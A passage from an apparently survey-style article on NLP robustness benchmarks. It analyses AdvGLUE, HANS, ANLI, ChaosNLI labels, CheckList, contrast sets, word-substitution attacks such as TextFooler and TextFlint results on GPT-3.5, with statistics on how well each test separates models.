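Deniz and colleagues don't report how many answers could not be parsed, but their results on the platform's other sentiment test, which rewrites the 872 SST-2 sentences in various styles, give an indication. Grok 3's ten scores on it all correspond to whole numbers of sentences out of 872. The ten scores of R1-Qwen2.5-14B fit a total of 197 instead, and those of its smaller version fit 91, so most of these two models' answers were probably dropped before scoring. Qwen2.5-14B without the extra training also scored 23% on the SST-2 part of AdvGLUE, which suggests that the problem is not confined to reasoning models.

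ChatGPT-4o's weak result on MultiNLI may have a related cause. It got 61 of 121 items right, while the original ChatGPT got 82 right in February 2023 on a set of the same size and origin. It would be strange if OpenAI's newer model were worse at inference. The platform uses a prompt in which models must answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the premise entails the hypothesis. For a neutral pair the expected answer is "maybe", but "no" is also truthful, because a neutral premise does not entail the hypothesis. Models that take the question literally are therefore marked wrong on those items. Scores on unaltered MultiNLI questions would settle the matter, but the aiXamine results don't include them.

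AdvGLUE's public set no longer separates the top models. DeepSeek Chat leads Gemini by seven items, which is half a standard error. A paired test would not show a significant difference either. DeepSeek is ahead by 17 items on two tasks and Gemini by 10 on two others, so they disagree on at least 27 items. Two equally good models would split 27 disagreements at least this unevenly about one time in four. DeepSeek leads ChatGPT-4o by 32 items, or 2.1 standard errors, but 29 of those items come from MultiNLI, where the prompt is doubtful. The set still separates DeepSeek Chat from Llama 3.1 8B, by 3.4 standard errors.

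Scores on the set as a whole have stagnated without reaching a ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index is about 0.83 for these scores, which counts as high, yet the best model misses a quarter of the items. The exception is RTE, where DeepSeek Chat got 74 of 81 items right and the 7-billion-parameter Fanar got 72. Both scores are around 90%, close to the 92% rate at which a single annotator agreed with the majority when Wang and colleagues built the set. On SST-2 that agreement rate was 87%, and only Grok 3 comes near it.

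AdvGLUE++ is large enough to detect much smaller gaps, but its 38,054 items are not independent. They come from roughly 5,000 source items, many of which appear in several versions from different attacks and surrogates. If each source counts only once, the standard error of a difference is about one point, and DeepSeek Chat's lead of 1.8 points over Gemini is not significant. If all the items were independent, the standard error would be under 0.4 points and the lead would be decisive.

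The QQP and RTE parts of AdvGLUE++ hardly distinguish between models. The seven best models in the aiXamine comparison range from large commercial systems to open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, yet all score between 45% and 54% on QQP and between 41% and 48% on RTE. Both tasks have two labels, so random guessing would do about as well as Grok 3. On the filtered items of AdvGLUE, the same seven models score 72–77% on QQP and 79–91% on RTE. Adding more items to AdvGLUE++ cannot fix this problem. The first repair to try would be having five people read each item, as AdvGLUE did from the start.

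## Adversarial NLI and HANS

HANS and Adversarial NLI (ANLI) are challenge sets made of new NLI pairs, whereas most AdvGLUE items are edited versions of old sentences. The HANS pairs come from templates, and the ANLI pairs come from writers trying to fool a model. Large language models' scores on ANLI still vary widely, but it is less clear that the models differ in robustness.

### Three rules that usually work

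*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS to test whether NLI classifiers answer "entailment" whenever the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. HANS also tests for two narrower versions of this rule.

| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: the premise entails anything made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
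| Subsequence: it entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent: it entails any complete grammatical part of itself | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

A classifier can learn these rules from MultiNLI's training data, which mostly supports them. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training examples in which the overlap rule gives the right answer and only 261 in which it gives the wrong one.

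HANS has five templates that follow each rule and five that break it, with 1,000 items generated from each template, for a total of 30,000. It uses only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction were often hard to tell apart in these sentences. BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, got nearly every item right where the rules work and scored far below chance where they fail. It got 39% on one type of sentence with "and", and 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

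Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy on a sample of HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers made about as many errors on one label as on the other, so they were probably not using the shortcut rules that HANS tests for.

BERT's failure came largely from its training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MultiNLI, BERT did very well on HANS. A model that is only prompted has not been fine-tuned on MultiNLI, so it should be less likely to follow the three rules. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) found some support for this in *Mind the instructions*. They prompted LLaMA and Alpaca models with a few worked examples, taken either from ordinary datasets such as MultiNLI or from adversarial ones such as HANS. The source of the examples hardly affected the models' scores on the adversarial datasets, whereas RoBERTa's scores depended heavily on which kind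 of dataset it was fine-tuned on.

### Three rounds of fooling a model

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in ANLI. Each worker received a short passage and a target label, and was asked for a hypothesis that fitted the label but would fool a model. If the model answered correctly, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model got it wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third broke ties. The development and test sets contain only confirmed model errors.

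The premise of one third-round item is a news report about a biker in hospital after hitting a lamppost. The hypothesis is "The lamppost was stationary." The model answered neutral, but the label is entailment. The worker explained that lampposts don't typically move.

In the first round, the workers tried to write items that a BERT model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI would misclassify. For the second and third rounds, Nie and colleagues used RoBERTa models trained on those datasets, a fact-checking dataset and the items from earlier rounds. The passages came from Wikipedia in the first two rounds, and the third added news, fiction, transcripts and how-to articles. The three test sets have 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 items, with equal numbers of each label, so random guessing gives 33% accuracy.

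Across Adversarial NLI's three rounds, the model disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of hypotheses, but the checkers confirmed model errors on only 9.5% of all hypotheses. About half of the writers' apparent successes in fooling the model therefore failed the check, as happened at a similar rate when people reviewed AdvGLUE's automatic edits.

Part of the difficulty of each ANLI round is specific to the family of the model it targeted. BERT was the target in the first round and RoBERTa in the other two. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa led BERT by 16 points on the first round's test set (73.8% to 57.4%) but by less than one point on the others. ANLI also contains some shortcuts. A RoBERTa model given only the hypotheses scored between 43% and 50%, and in the second and third rounds a version given the passages as well scored only two or three points higher.

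### Six base models in 2024

By the time of ChatGPT, developers had mostly stopped reporting NLI scores. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the old datasets could still separate models. It covered Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and three models from Mistral. All six were base models, which are pretrained but not later trained to follow instructions. The datasets were SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS, the third round of ANLI, and alphaNLI, in which a model reads two observations and picks the more likely explanation. Each prompt listed the possible answers as lettered options, and the model's answer was the letter it gave the highest probability.

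Every model did poorly on everything except alphaNLI when the prompt contained no worked examples. One example helped a lot, three or four brought most of the remaining gain, and scores levelled off at around ten. With examples in the prompt, there was a clear gap between smaller and larger models on almost all the sets. ANLI was the hardest, and even the 405-billion-parameter model scored below 70% on it. Madaan and colleagues found almost no evidence that leaked test items had raised the scores.

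AlphaNLI was the exception. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 86.4% and the 405-billion-parameter one 85.5%, a difference of 0.7 standard errors.

They also trained two Llama-style models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens and tested them during training. The 70-billion-parameter model began to improve on ANLI after about 250 billion tokens and passed a fine-tuned BERT after 500 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model never rose above chance on HANS, MultiNLI or SNLI. Its scores also fluctuated so much that these sets would be of little use for comparing nearby checkpoints of a small model.

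Some of the spread between sizes probably comes from the answer format. A single example can hardly teach a model to judge entailment, but it does show that the answer should be a letter. If small models are worse at picking this up, they will score lower on any test with lettered answers. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, a 2026 study discussed below, asked for the label as a word instead, and OLMo 3 7B, also a base model, got 88.8% on MultiNLI without any examples. OLMo is newer and had different training data, so the format may not fully explain the difference.

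### A hundred labels for one item

The best models answered most MultiNLI items correctly, so Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the largest Llama model's errors. The label was at least somewhat open to interpretation in all 40. To measure this ambiguity, they used ChaosNLI, which has labels from 100 people for each item.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built ChaosNLI from 4,645 items in SNLI, MultiNLI and alphaNLI. From SNLI and MultiNLI, they chose items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. To screen out careless workers, they mixed in hidden test items with near-unanimous labels and blocked anyone who scored below 75% on them.

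One MultiNLI item has the premise "Sorry but that's how it is" and the hypothesis "This is how things are and there are no apologies about it." Of the 100 people, 48 chose entailment, 40 contradiction and 12 neutral. The official label is contradiction, so Llama was marked correct for choosing it, although 60 of the 100 people chose a different label.

The new majority label differed from the official one on 32% of the MultiNLI items in ChaosNLI. These items make up 5% of MultiNLI's whole development set, but the full share could be higher because nobody relabelled the items on which four or five annotators had agreed. The table shows accuracy on the 1,599 relabelled items under each set of labels. The last row gives the accuracy of the majority vote of a second group of 100 people on a sample of 200 items.

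| | Official labels, % | New majority labels, % |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned (2020) | 67.4 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Second group of people | 66 | 86 |

Under the official labels, the fine-tuned RoBERTa scores higher than the largest Llama and about as well as the crowd. Under the new labels, it scores six points below Llama and more than 20 below the crowd. This is probably because RoBERTa learned from about 900,000 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs how those annotators tended to label, including where most other people would disagree. *SHALA-LLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately produced a similar effect by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the full spread of human labels, which raised its accuracy on the MultiNLI part of ChaosNLI from 65% to 76%. That is higher than the 405-billion-parameter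 Llama's score, though the two models may not have been tested on the same items.

Changing the labels also changes which models the test can separate. The gap between the two larger Llamas is 6.4 points (3.7 standard errors) under the official labels, but only 2.1 points (1.3 standard errors) under the new ones. A statistically significant gap between two models can therefore depend on labels that most people would reject.

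Low-agreement items make up 16% of the MultiNLI development set but, by a rough calculation, account for between 30% and 60% of the largest Llama's errors. The model got about 575 of these 1,599 relabelled items wrong. If it scored between 80% and 90% on the whole set, as the best models did on the easier sets, it made between 1,000 and 2,000 errors in total. The error analysis by Madaan and colleagues is a weaker guide because the examples they print all come from ChaosNLI, which consists of ambiguous items. If all 40 errors came from there, it is no surprise that they looked ambiguous.

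The new labels also show a larger gap between people and models on alphaNLI. The second group of people scored 88.5% against the official labels, barely above the best Llama. They scored 97% against the new labels, while the best Llama scored 87%. AlphaNLI is therefore stagnant for these models, rather than saturated, by the definitions used earlier.

### Eight models in November 2026

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) mainly studied the effect of deleting words from NLI items, but they also reported scores on the unaltered text. They used one prompt, which asks for a one-word answer on whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They switched reasoning off for every model except Grok 4.7, which cannot run without it. They tested Grok 4.7 on only the first 400 items of each task.

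The last column of the table covers 148 new items based on Wikipedia text from September 2026 or later. Two other language models were told to avoid well-known shortcuts when writing the hypotheses, and the researchers kept only items for which human readers' labels matched the intended ones.

| Model | ANLI, average of three rounds, % | MultiNLI, % | New items, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning, subset) | 77.9 | 71.8 | 93.9 |
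| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2 | 88.9 | 97.3 |
| GPT-4o | 71.4 | 81.5 | 94.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6 | 80.7 | 93.2 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6 | 89.3 | 98.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7 | 74.2 | 96.6 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 56.1 | 87.8 | – |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6 | 67.2 | 98.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4 | 88.8 | 94.6 |

(The RoBERTa row combines two models: a large one trained on ANLI and other NLI data, and a smaller one trained on MultiNLI.)

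ANLI is far from saturated on these figures. Qwen leads GPT-4o by 3.4 standard errors, and Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index for the top five is about 0.03, which counts as low. Only first place is uncertain, because Grok's lead over Qwen is slightly under two standard errors even if Grok answered 400 items from each round.

The ranking of models on ANLI is strange, however. GPT-4o, from 2024, beats the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 14 points on ANLI but loses to it by eight points on the two-label RTE. DeepSeek's ANLI score is also statistically tied with that of the fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model from 2019. Across the eight language models, the rank correlation between ANLI and MultiNLI scores is about 0.05, so a model's rank on one test barely predicts its rank on the other. Two tests of the same skill should correlate more strongly than that, although eight models are too few for a precise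 estimate.

### What else the scores measure

One reason for the odd order is answer bias, a tendency to give one answer too often. DeepSeek gave the same answer to 52% of MultiNLI items, although no label is right for more than about 35%, so at least 17 points of its 26% error rate there come from wrongly giving that answer. On the first round of ANLI, Muse Glimmer gave one answer to 56% of items, although each label is right for only a third.

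Talman and Chatzikyriakidis partly correct for this by subtracting each answer's average score over all the items before picking the highest. This "centring" can change whether a test separates two models. On MultiNLI, OLMo 3 32B leads OLMo 3 7B by half a point in raw accuracy, about one standard error, and by 2.5 points after centring, more than five standard errors. But centring adds only two or three points to either model's ANLI average, so it wouldn't close the large gaps in the table. The scores on the new items are centred wherever the model provides answer scores, which may partly explain why DeepSeek and Muse Glimmer do so well there.

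Grok has the opposite pattern from most of the others, ranking first on ANLI but second to last among the language models on MultiNLI. It would be odd for a model to be good at hard inferences and bad at easy ones, so Grok may label MultiNLI examples more strictly than the crowd workers did, answering "neutral" where they accepted a loose entailment. A breakdown of its errors by label would test this.

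The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Weber and colleagues tested LLaMA and Alpaca models on 600 ANLI items under 1,536 combinations of model and prompt settings. The larger models' scores ranged from below chance to 67%, and the phrasing of the instruction had the biggest effect. That range is wider than the 26.5 points between the top and bottom of the 2026 table, which used only one prompt. Larger and instruction-tuned models were more consistent, so current models probably vary less, but a second prompt could still change the ranking of models in the middle of the table.

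Disputed labels are a weaker explanation for ANLI than for MultiNLI. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), a linguist spent several hundred hours reviewing all 3,200 development items and judged about 3% of the labels wrong and another 3% or so ambiguous. If the test items are similar, the accuracy ceiling is around 95%, far above Grok's 78%. The ceiling may be somewhat lower, because the linguist could see the official labels and may have been inclined to accept them. ChaosNLI can't settle the matter because it contains no ANLI items.

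A few labels are also out of date. One item describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror film that remakes a 1978 film. The hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old, and the label is entailment, which was correct in 2019. In 2026, a model that knows the date and subtracts correctly will be marked wrong.

The larger problem is that ANLI has no easier version of each item for comparison. Williams and colleagues found that about 60% of the items depend on outside facts or a sense of what is plausible, and that 41% of first-round items involve numbers, often dates and ages. A model can therefore gain many points by knowing more or doing arithmetic better. The workers also chose these items for their effect on BERT and RoBERTa, and nobody has selected them against Qwen or Grok. For current models, ANLI is better described as a hard inference test than as a robustness test.

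HANS has a built-in comparison, since half of its items follow a rule and half break it. A model that gets 80% on both halves isn't relying on the rules, while one that gets 99% on the first half and 61% on the second probably is. Both have an overall accuracy of 80%, so a HANS score is informative about robustness only if the two halves are reported separately. Even then, a model that misunderstands one construction can get 1,000 items wrong, because the 30,000 items come from just 30 templates.

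## CheckList, contrast sets and automatic attacks

CheckList and contrast sets make comparisons like the one in HANS, but between sentences that differ by only a few words. Automatic attacks such as TextFooler also make small edits, but they search for edits that change one particular model's answer.

### CheckList's three types of test

Ribeiro and colleagues modelled CheckList on the kind of software testing in which engineers check what a program does without looking at its code. The user fills in a grid whose rows are skills, such as handling negation, names, typos or the order of events, and whose columns are the following types of test.

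- **A minimum functionality test** is a batch of simple items with known answers. A template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces "I didn't love the food" and many similar sentences, all negative. Google's commercial sentiment system got 76.4% of the negation items wrong.
- **An invariance test** makes a label-preserving change and checks that the answer stays the same. Replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline should not affect its sentiment, but Google's system changed its prediction for 20.8% of tweets.
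- **A directional expectation test** makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make it more positive. Google's system gave a noticeably more positive score in 34.6% of cases.

Nobody has to label the tweets for the last two types, because they compare the model's answers with each other.

The results for detecting duplicate questions were worse. A RoBERTa model with 91.3% accuracy on QQP failed every item in several tests. It labeled every pair like "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?" as different questions, and every pair like "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" as duplicates. Random guessing would have got about half of these pairs right, so the model must have learned a systematic error about word order.

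The items in a minimum functionality test often all have the same right answer, which makes a single test easy to misread. RoBERTa made no errors on question pairs that asked about someone's life before and after becoming, say, an agent, but it failed 34.4% of another batch in which "before" and "after" also made the difference. A model that leans towards "not a duplicate" can pass the first test without distinguishing the two words.

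### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* presents edited versions of test items from ten existing datasets. Researchers, in most cases the datasets' own creators, made small edits by hand that usually change the right answer. In PERSPECTRUM, for example, a model has to decide whether an argument supports or opposes a claim. The original claim is that schools should require uniforms, and the argument is that uniforms emphasise socio-economic divisions, so the answer is "against". When the claim is edited to say that schools should ban uniforms, the same argument supports it and the answer becomes "for".

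The editors chose their edits without watching a model fail, so their items, unlike AdvGLUE's, should not be tied to the weaknesses of BERT or RoBERTa. Producing around 1,000 edited items took about a week of work for most datasets. The table shows some of the 2020 results. Consistency is the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original.

| Dataset | Model | Original items, % | Edited items, % | Consistency, % |
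|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| ROPES (cause and effect in a passage) | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| English parsing | A pre-BERT parser | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The edited items could be harder than the originals, so the researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, using items that other members of the team had edited. Their scores barely changed on IMDb (94.3% to 93.9%) and fell by three points on ROPES (76% to 73%). The largest drop was seven points, on Quoref.

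### How pairs separate models that tie

Two models can have the same accuracy and very different consistency. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, worked out how different. Suppose a test has $n$ pairs of items and a model gets $a$ of the $2n$ items right. The number of pairs $c$ in which it gets both right must then satisfy

$$\max(0,\,a-n)\;\le\; c\;\le\;\lfloor a/2\rfloor .$$

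With 100 pairs and 150 right answers, the number of pairs with both answers right, $c$, can be anywhere from 50 to 75. A model with $c=50$ misses one item in each of 50 pairs, while one with $c=75$ misses both items in each of 25 pairs. Both models are 75% accurate, but their consistency differs by 25 points, or 3.8 standard errors.

The difference matters because a shortcut tends to produce a particular pattern of errors. A model that ignores the edited word and gives both items in a pair the same answer gets at most one of them right when the right answers differ, so it can reach 50% accuracy with zero consistency. A model that answers everything correctly for half of the passages and everything incorrectly for the rest also has 50% accuracy, but its consistency is 50%.

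The parser in the table comes close to the first pattern. The researchers picked sentences such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and changed the ending to "with great urgency". The final phrase belongs to "talks" in the original and to "demanded" in the edited version. The parser mostly attached the phrase to the same word whatever the ending was. It got about 55% of the items right. If its errors had fallen at random, its consistency would have been around 31%, but it was 17.3%.

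Johnson and Marasović turn this comparison into a measure called relative consistency. They count all the ways of placing $a$ right answers among the $2n$ items, and work out what share of them gives exactly $c$ consistent pairs:

$$P(c\mid a)=\frac{\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{\,a-2c}}{\binom{2n}{a}}.$$

Relative consistency is the sum of these probabilities from the lowest possible $c$ up to the model's own. It was close to zero for the parser and 97.8% for RoBERTa on ROPES, although the two had almost the same ordinary consistency. RoBERTa got fewer items right, but when it got one item in a pair right, it tended to get the other right too.

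A high value is weaker evidence than a low one because the formula, as Johnson and Marasović acknowledge, treats all items as equally difficult. Two questions about the same passage are often both easy or both hard, which alone raises consistency above what random errors would give.

Pairs also become less useful as models improve. For groups of $k$ items and an error rate $e$, consistency lies between $1-ke$ and $1-e$ if $ke \le 1$. Two models with 98% accuracy can therefore differ in consistency by at most two points on pairs. With groups of ten, their consistency could be anywhere from 80% to 98%. A suite meant for very strong models needs larger groups or harder items.

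### An audit of models up to 13 billion parameters

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, checked which of the usual robustness tests were still difficult for models larger and better trained than BERT. They collected 101 pairs of training and test sets from 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022, then fine-tuned 19 models from five families, ranging from 60 million to 13 billion parameters. They did not test very large models such as GPT-4, or any that developers could fine-tune only through a paid service.

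Fourteen of the combinations no longer exposed a problem, because at least one model scored above 90% on ordinary test items and lost no more than three points on items from a different source. In most cases, a small model was enough. Results were particularly good in sentiment analysis, where an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on SST-2's film reviews scored 96.0% on SST-2 and 97.5% on Yelp's reviews of businesses. In some of the other 87 combinations, the models also lost little but started below 90%, so not all of the 87 were failures.

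Challenge sets gave more varied results. The table shows the best score on several of these sets by any model that scored at least 85% on ordinary items.

| Challenge set | Best score, % | Change from ordinary items, points |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb contrast set, edited reviews | 95.7 | −0.3 |
| Breaking NLI (inferences that depend on a single word) | 97.9 | +6.7 |
| SNLI, hard part | 85.5 | −6.6 |
| Adversarial NLI, third round | 49.6 | −42.5 |
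| PAWS-QQP | 50.9 | −42.2 |
| SQuAD with distractor sentences (F1) | 84.1 | −9.7 |
| BoolQ contrast set | 79.3 | −9.9 |

(The study also lists 98.9% for HANS as a whole, but that figure repeats the score on its lexical-overlap part. The best scores on the other two parts were 70% and 71%.)

PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), a 2019 dataset, contains pairs that share most of their words whether or not they mean the same thing, such as "Can a dog outrun a cat?" and "Can a cat outrun a dog?" The models had been trained on QQP, where pairs with many words in common are usually duplicates, and the best of them scored at about chance on PAWS-QQP.

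Some of these failures come from the training data. When Gupta and colleagues trained the largest T5 on WANLI, an NLI dataset written jointly by people and a language model, its accuracy no longer fell on HANS or the hard part of SNLI. But it scored only 78.3% on WANLI's own test items, so any drop was measured from a lower starting point.

Models with high accuracy on an ordinary test set can still do poorly on CheckList. All the duplicate-question models scored above 89% on QQP, but their accuracy on 53 CheckList tests went as low as 51%, for the small model OPT-125M. No model exceeded 95% accuracy on more than 45% of the tests, and on seven tests none exceeded 60%. Larger models were generally better, but the gains levelled off, and on several tests a larger model did at least ten points worse than a smaller one from the same family. Two newer 13-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and TüLU-2,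 did no better than the 11-billion-parameter T5.

CheckList therefore still separated these models after their QQP scores had converged. As described earlier, a small preference for one answer can move a whole test from pass to fail, which weakens the comparison. But the 53 tests require different answers, so some of these effects should cancel out.

### Flan-T5 on contrast sets

For contrast sets, Gupta and colleagues prompted the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 with eight worked examples. The model's instruction tuning had included the training data of every dataset they used except CondaQA, which tests negation.

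Flan-T5's consistency was far below its accuracy on the original items. Asking it to write out its reasoning did not raise consistency on any dataset, and taking a majority vote over several written-out answers raised it on only two. LLaMA-2 and TüLU-2 were even less consistent on average.

Some gap is inevitable because consistency is the stricter measure, so comparing with the 2020 results is more informative. Flan-T5 improved a lot on ROPES, Quoref, MC-TACO and IMDb. Its accuracy also rose on BoolQ and DROP (a reading test that involves arithmetic), but without a matching rise in consistency. This is more worrying because it suggests the model got better at the kind of question in the original dataset without getting better at identifying what is being asked.

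People are not perfectly consistent either, and nobody seems to have measured how consistent they are on these sets. On ROPES, the researchers scored 76% on the original items and 73% on the edited ones, so their consistency was between 49% and 73%. Even a model as good as the researchers would look inconsistent there. On IMDb, the best fine-tuned model in the audit scored slightly higher on the edited reviews than the researchers had, so accuracy on that set probably does little to separate newer models.

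### How TextFooler and DeepWordBug work

TextFooler attacks a classifier roughly as follows.

1. It takes an item that the classifier gets right and notes the probability of the right label.
2. It removes each word in turn and measures how much that probability changes. The words with the largest effect go to the top of a list.
3. For the word at the top, it looks up possible synonyms in a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways lie close together. It keeps only candidates with the same part of speech.
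4. It tries the candidates. If one changes the classifier's answer, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise it keeps the most damaging replacement and moves on to the next word on the list.

DeepWordBug also ranks the words by importance, but it edits their letters instead of replacing whole words. It swaps two neighbouring letters, or inserts, deletes or substitutes one. A person can usually still read the result.

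TextFooler is more likely to change a text's meaning, because words used in similar ways don't always mean the same thing. Such a change matters more in NLI than in sorting news articles by topic.

### Correcting the attack success rate

The usual attack success rate takes the set $C$ of items that the classifier originally got right, and counts the share for which the attack finds an edit that makes the answer wrong. This assumes that the right answer has not changed. Gupta and colleagues count an attack only if it meets two further conditions:

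$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\,f(x')\neq y\;\text{ and }\;y'=y\;\text{ and }\;d(x')=\text{real}\,\bigr].$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x'$ is the edited text, and $y$ and $y'$ are the correct labels before and after the edit. The detector $d$ is a separate BERT model that classifies a text as genuine or the product of an attack. A detector could stop every attack by rejecting everything, so it must not reject too many genuine texts. This one wrongly flagged 6.6% of genuine MultiNLI items and 0.8% of those in AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic.

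With the correction, TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on MultiNLI, fell from 94.9% to 6%. DeepWordBug's success rate fell less, by an average of 51.5 points on MultiNLI and 20.3 on AG News.

The 6% figure is weak evidence of GPT2-XL's own robustness. On MultiNLI, TextFooler changed the true label of about 40% of items, averaged over the 19 models. If GPT2-XL is typical, removing those items alone would lower the success rate from 94.9% to about 55%, so valid edits would still fool the classifier on roughly half of the items. Most of the remaining drop to 6% must then come from the detector, which Gupta and colleagues had trained on TextFooler's own edits.

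On MultiNLI, the detector also stopped between 40% and 84% of the valid edits from attacks it had not seen in training, except for BAE, an attack that uses BERT to suggest replacements. But none of these attacks were designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about it could search for edits that fool both models, and the success rate would probably rise again.

The label check is also approximate. Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4 to determine the true label of each edited text and estimated the model's error rate at 10–20%. One of the researchers also labelled 100 edited texts for each combination of attack and dataset.

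| Dataset and attack | GPT-4 agreed with the person, % | Person could not assign a clear label, % |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, TextFooler | 80.0 | 35 |
| MultiNLI, DeepWordBug | 84.3 | 17 |
| AG News, TextFooler | 98.9 | 12 |
| AG News, DeepWordBug | 95.8 | 4 |

The agreement figures leave out the texts that the person could not label. GPT-4's errors probably make the attacks look somewhat weaker than they are, because any wrong label on an item whose true label hasn't changed counts as a changed label. The unclear texts make the attacks look stronger whenever GPT-4 guesses the original label. The study attacked only 100 items per dataset, so a success rate of 6% means about six items.

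Attack success rate is still a poor measure of robustness when nobody checks the edits. A person could not make sense of about a third of TextFooler's MultiNLI edits, which fits with how often crowd workers rejected edits when they checked AdvGLUE. A 95% success rate on unchecked edits mostly shows that the search is good at finding edits that change the output.

### TextFlint on GPT-3.5

Most of TextFlint's transformations work on models that return only text. In *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) tested text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, with 66 of them, using about 116,000 items from 21 datasets. They highlight drops of up to 36 points in NLI and 44 points in sentiment analysis.

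The table compares GPT-3.5 with a fine-tuned BERT on some of the more revealing tests. The GPT-3.5 scores are averages over three prompts, each with three worked examples.

| Dataset and edit | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, distractor sentence (F1) | 89.6 | 68.0 | 87.1 | 32.5 |
| MultiNLI (new genres), added sentence | 73.7 | 37.9 | 84.4 | 55.3 |
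| MultiNLI (new genres), antonym | 96.3 | 89.6 | 85.1 | 55.7 |
| SNLI, antonym | 94.7 | 45.4 | 91.6 | 94.8 |
| Restaurant reviews, other opinions reversed | 93.0 | 71.0 | 90.6 | 53.1 |

The added sentence in the second row produced the 36-point drop. The largest drop in the table is on SNLI, at 49 points. The 44-point drop in sentiment analysis came from the restaurant reviews when the prompt had no worked examples. In that task the model judges the opinion about one thing, such as the food, while TextFlint reverses the opinions about other things, such as the service. Adding three worked examples halved the drop to 22 points. On ordinary film reviews from IMDb, no edit lowered GPT-3.5's score by more than about three points.

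GPT-3.5 was thus much more robust than BERT to a distractor in reading comprehension and much less robust to an added sentence in NLI. A single robustness score for each model would not show this difference.

Some of the NLI failures may come from a bias toward one answer rather than from misreading each item. With no worked examples, GPT-3.5 scored 34.1% on SNLI items with an added sentence, and its scores were almost identical under the three prompts. Each label is correct for about a third of SNLI items, so the model probably gave the same answer to nearly all of them.

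The antonym test is especially vulnerable to this because replacing a word with its opposite tends to turn entailments into contradictions. The older model text-davinci-001 scored only about 40% on MultiNLI with one worked example. On the items chosen for the antonym test, it got 98% right before the edit and 4% after, as expected if it always answered "entailment". On SNLI, with three examples, its accuracy rose from 41% to 90% after the edit. Neither change is strong evidence about robustness. Scoring each original together with its edited version would help, since a model that always gives the same answer can't get both right when the edit changes the correct answer.

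A smaller study found that edited items can separate models better than the originals. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023) tested inference from tables of facts in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*. They edited the hypotheses by hand and with tools including CheckList and TextAttack, adding typos or changing numbers, places and negations. Without worked examples, GPT-3.5's average accuracy fell from 69.5% on the original items to 57.6% on the edited ones, and that of an 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 fell from 74.0% to 66.1%. The gap between the two models grew from 4.5 points to 8.5, or from about 2.8 to 4.8 standard errors if all 1,500 items are independent.

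### GPT-4 and later models

Few published results seem to exist for GPT-4-class and later models on the original CheckList tests, the 2020 contrast sets, PAWS or TextFlint. High scores on other benchmarks don't show how these models would do, since models with over 89% accuracy on QQP did so badly on CheckList. The old failures don't show it either, because most came from models fine-tuned on one dataset. As with HANS, a model that is only prompted may not have learned the shortcut, and it could do far better on PAWS for that reason alone.

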